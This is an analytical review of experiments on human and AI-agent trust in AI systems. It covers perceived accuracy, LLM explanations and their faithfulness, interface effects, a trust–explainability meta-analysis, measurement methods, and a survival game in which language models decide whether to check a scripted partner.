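*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which a program's accuracy stayed at 80 percent and people estimated it after each of three rounds. In the first, 107 people checked whether the program had found the faces in photographs, and their estimates fell over the rounds. In the other two, 144 online workers and 94 students checked whether a program had correctly sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and their estimates rose. The round accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in estimates in the face experiment, and about 17 and 5 percent in the two textbook experiments.

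Some participants in the faces experiment only marked each output as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes the program had drawn. Those who corrected the boxes took a more negative view of how the program had changed, an effect that accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. Honeycutt and colleagues also say in their abstract that giving such feedback lowered trust, but in this experiment answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups.

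If people's beliefs about a model drift while the model stays the same, a change in the model can't be the cause. This doesn't make their trust unwarranted, because trust can respond to a model's capability and to other things as well. Testing whether it responds to capability requires varying the capability. Honeycutt and colleagues did this in an earlier version of the faces experiment, where the program's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the rounds. They report no significant findings.

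Taken at face value, the results show that people's trust did not respond to a real change in what the program could do. The evidence is weak, though, because a small study can miss a real effect. If accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, for example, a participant would see only three more errors in a round of 30 images.

These experiments also lack the vulnerability that the formal definition of trust requires. People can see for themselves whether a photograph contains a face, and the 2026 analysis excluded anyone who correctly judged fewer than 75 percent of either the program's right outputs or its wrong ones. Everyone who remained could therefore do without the program, so their opinions about its accuracy were not trust in the formal sense.

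### Changing the explanation

Other experimenters keep accuracy fixed and vary what comes with an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They were in five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers. The rates for wrong answers in the table follow from the accuracy and recall that Palod and colleagues report.

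| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

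In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as two-sided arguments did. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. These results don't support the sharp contrast that Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that only two-sided arguments help people tell right from wrong answers, while reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade without informing. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent, although they write that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it.

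The one distinctive effect of two-sided arguments was to lower acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points. Each group had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Any trust the arguments produced was not intrinsic, because another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after R1 had answered. They do not record how R1 reached its answers, so someone who found an argument convincing was agreeing with reasoning that R1 may never have used. R1 did write the full reasoning, but the experiment did not test whether that reasoning was faithful.

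People seem unable to detect unfaithful explanations without help. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people gave answers with unfaithful explanations the same trustworthiness ratings as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two separately. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning, and the ratings cannot show that anyone does if false reasoning is rated the same as true reasoning.

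Another difficulty with exam problems is that R1 may tend to be right on the easier ones, and a participant who half remembers the physics may accept those answers based on her own knowledge. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes a design that avoids this. An AI chooses between two displays of dots and reports its confidence, and the participant decides whether it was correct. Both displays contain the same number of dots, so looking at them doesn't help. The AI is right half the time, and its confidence follows one of four patterns: standard, overconfident, underconfident or reversed. Participants can do reliably better than chance only by learning how its confidence relates to its errors.

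That is close to what Jacovi and colleagues mean by trust in a model's correctness, but the stakes are tiny, at one cent per correct judgment.

### Changing the interface or the wording

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) compared four kinds of explanation, from static to highly interactive, in an experiment presented as a game. The form and interactivity of the explanations affected how much trust people reported. Long passages of text or numbers tired and confused them. The paper also suggests that people tolerate a model's errors more readily when the process seems transparent and participatory, and it recommends interactive explanations to build trustworthy AI.

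The definitions suggest a less favorable reading. If a model makes the same errors and people mind them less because they can click on the explanation, the extra trust comes from the interface, as it did for the doctor who liked the elegant screens, and the model is no more trustworthy as a classifier. One could argue that a chance to take part is worth having in itself, and that the model keeps a contract to provide it. That would justify trusting the model to be open, but not trusting its classifications to be right. The paper also lists as limitations its moderate sample and its measurement of only reported trust.

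The same question arises with language models, whose fluent answers sound equally assured whether they are right or wrong. Palod and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy after reading its ordinary explanations. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the text made them rely less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies are useful evidence for readers who have no other way to check an answer, even though they are a flaw in the writing.

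### Why a positive correlation isn't enough

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in their results. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with only about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

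The average also hides large differences. By Atf and Lewis's estimate, about 78 percent of the variation between the studies' results reflects more than chance. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which implies that most of these lie within

0.196 ± 1.96 × √0.009

or between about 0.01 and 0.38. In some settings explainability and trust are almost unrelated, and in others the correlation is nearly twice the average.

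Even a very high correlation between seeing an explanation and trusting a model would not show that the trust was warranted. Suppose people's trust in both a good model and a poor one starts at 60 out of 100. A persuasive explanation raises it to 75 for both models. A revealing explanation raises it to 75 for the good model and lowers it to 45 for the poor one, so average trust stays at 60. Only the persuasive explanation produces a positive correlation, even though only the revealing one makes trust depend on what the model can do.

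A meta-analysis could distinguish the two if each study recorded how good its model was and reported trust separately for good and poor models. Two-thirds of the studies in Atf and Lewis's sample measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the rest used interviews and observation.

### Asking people and watching them

What people say about an AI can differ from how they act on its advice. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants rated R1's reasoning and the summaries of it as the least helpful material for understanding how the model had reached its answers, yet those who read the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than any other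 group.

People answering questionnaires may also not distinguish between the concepts researchers ask about. Ventura and colleagues had participants rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and found that participants could hardly tell the three apart. A high trust rating may therefore be only a high estimate of accuracy. Such an estimate covers the perception clause of the formal definition but not the acceptance of vulnerability.

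Measuring trust through behavior is not simple either. Benk and Sokol observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. But someone may follow a prediction without trusting the AI, because she has no better idea.

Payment schemes can also blur the difference between trust and distrust. A participant in Palod and colleagues' experiment missed out on 25 cents if she accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Rejecting an answer was therefore a bet that the AI was wrong, like reversing the biased classifier's answers for Group B. Distrust in the formal sense means refusing the risk, which she could not do. She could have done so if the experiment had paid a guaranteed 15 cents for skipping a problem. If she cared only about her average earnings, she would then skip any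 answer she thought had a 40 to 60 percent chance of being right.

*CRiDiT* (2026) describes software meant to combine both kinds of evidence. It calculates a trustworthiness score for the machine and an estimate of the user's trust, and reports the gap between them while she works. It also records her ratings and whether she accepts, rejects or queries each output. Only 15 people have taken part in the experiment so far, five in each of three scenarios. They could see the scores and warnings, so the software may have changed the trust it was measuring.

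### Trust between AI agents

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) measures trust without asking participants about it. Language models play a survival game in teams of four. Each player knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if someone submits a password made up of all four answers. A player can pay one coin to see another player's puzzle and solve it independently. A player that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates a player at random.

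Players A, B and C were copies of the model under test. Player D followed a script that let Chen decide when D would be wrong. Chen treats a drop in paid checks as trust, much as Ferrario and Loi treat trust as an absence of monitoring. Because some models are more cautious than others, Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

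| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong only in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Chen's main result is that the first four models check 60 to 85 percent less when they can remember a reliable partner. For GPT-5.4-mini, Chen calls the drop small but significant in the main text but treats it as not significant in the appendix. Each model had only five runs with a reliable partner, so the exact figures are uncertain.

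This comparison changes the models' memory, not D's reliability. The last two columns are a better test of whether trust follows trustworthiness, because D's record differs between them and the models have memory in both. A single early mistake nearly tripled GPT-5.1's checks and returned Gemini 3.1 Pro to its level without memory, but made no difference to Sonnet's total.

Sonnet did react to a worse record. When D was wrong in the first two games, the share of Sonnet's checks aimed at D's puzzle rose from 24 to 57 percent. When D was instead wrong in games one and five, the share stayed at 24 percent. Sonnet's checking therefore depended on the spacing of D's mistakes as well as their number. Spacing would matter to a sensible player if mistakes tended to come in runs, but the later games in Chen's schedules gave no sign that they did.

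Chen also argues that compulsory checking is not a safety policy, since Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and survived least often. In runs where D made at least one mistake, 99 percent of Flash's deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. But this result depends on the rules. If waiting had carried no penalty and a wrong password had killed the whole team, Flash's caution might have been the best strategy. Chen accepts that the scores are specific to this game.

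### How close the experiments come to a full test

The table compares five studies with two of the main requirements, a real change in capability and a trustor with something to lose.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What a failure by the AI could cost the trustor |
|---|---|---|
| Newen and colleagues | Stated accuracy and charts | Nothing |
| Ventura and colleagues | The introduction and the set of cases | Nothing directly, but misjudging the AI cost part of a bonus |
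| Honeycutt and colleagues' earlier experiment | The program's real accuracy | Little, since people could see the errors themselves |
| Palod and colleagues | The explanation | 25 cents for each wrong answer accepted |
| Chen | D's real reliability | A coin for each check, or elimination from the game |

None of the studies of people meets every requirement. Honeycutt and colleagues' earlier experiment comes closest on changing the model, but its participants hardly depended on the model. Chen's experiment has both a real change and a penalty, but its trustors are language models, while the 2021 definition is about human trust. Partial versions of the test are common. Benk and Sokol describe changing trustworthiness and measuring reliance as the typical way to check whether trust is appropriate, but this measures reliance instead of trust.

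The experiments have tested the perception clause most thoroughly, because nearly all of them measure how accurate people think the AI is. They have tested the acceptance of vulnerability only with small sums of money. The contract is almost always about giving correct answers. None of these studies tested a contract about fairness, although a researcher could do so by making a credit model less fair to one group, keeping its overall accuracy the same, and measuring whether applicants' trust falls.

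Intrinsic trust has had the least direct testing. To test it, researchers would need an explanation they had independently found to be faithful, participants with relevant prior beliefs, and a change in the model's reasoning that the explanation correctly reported. Without such a change, they could show that people like what they read about the model, but not that people's trust would change if the model began to reason badly.
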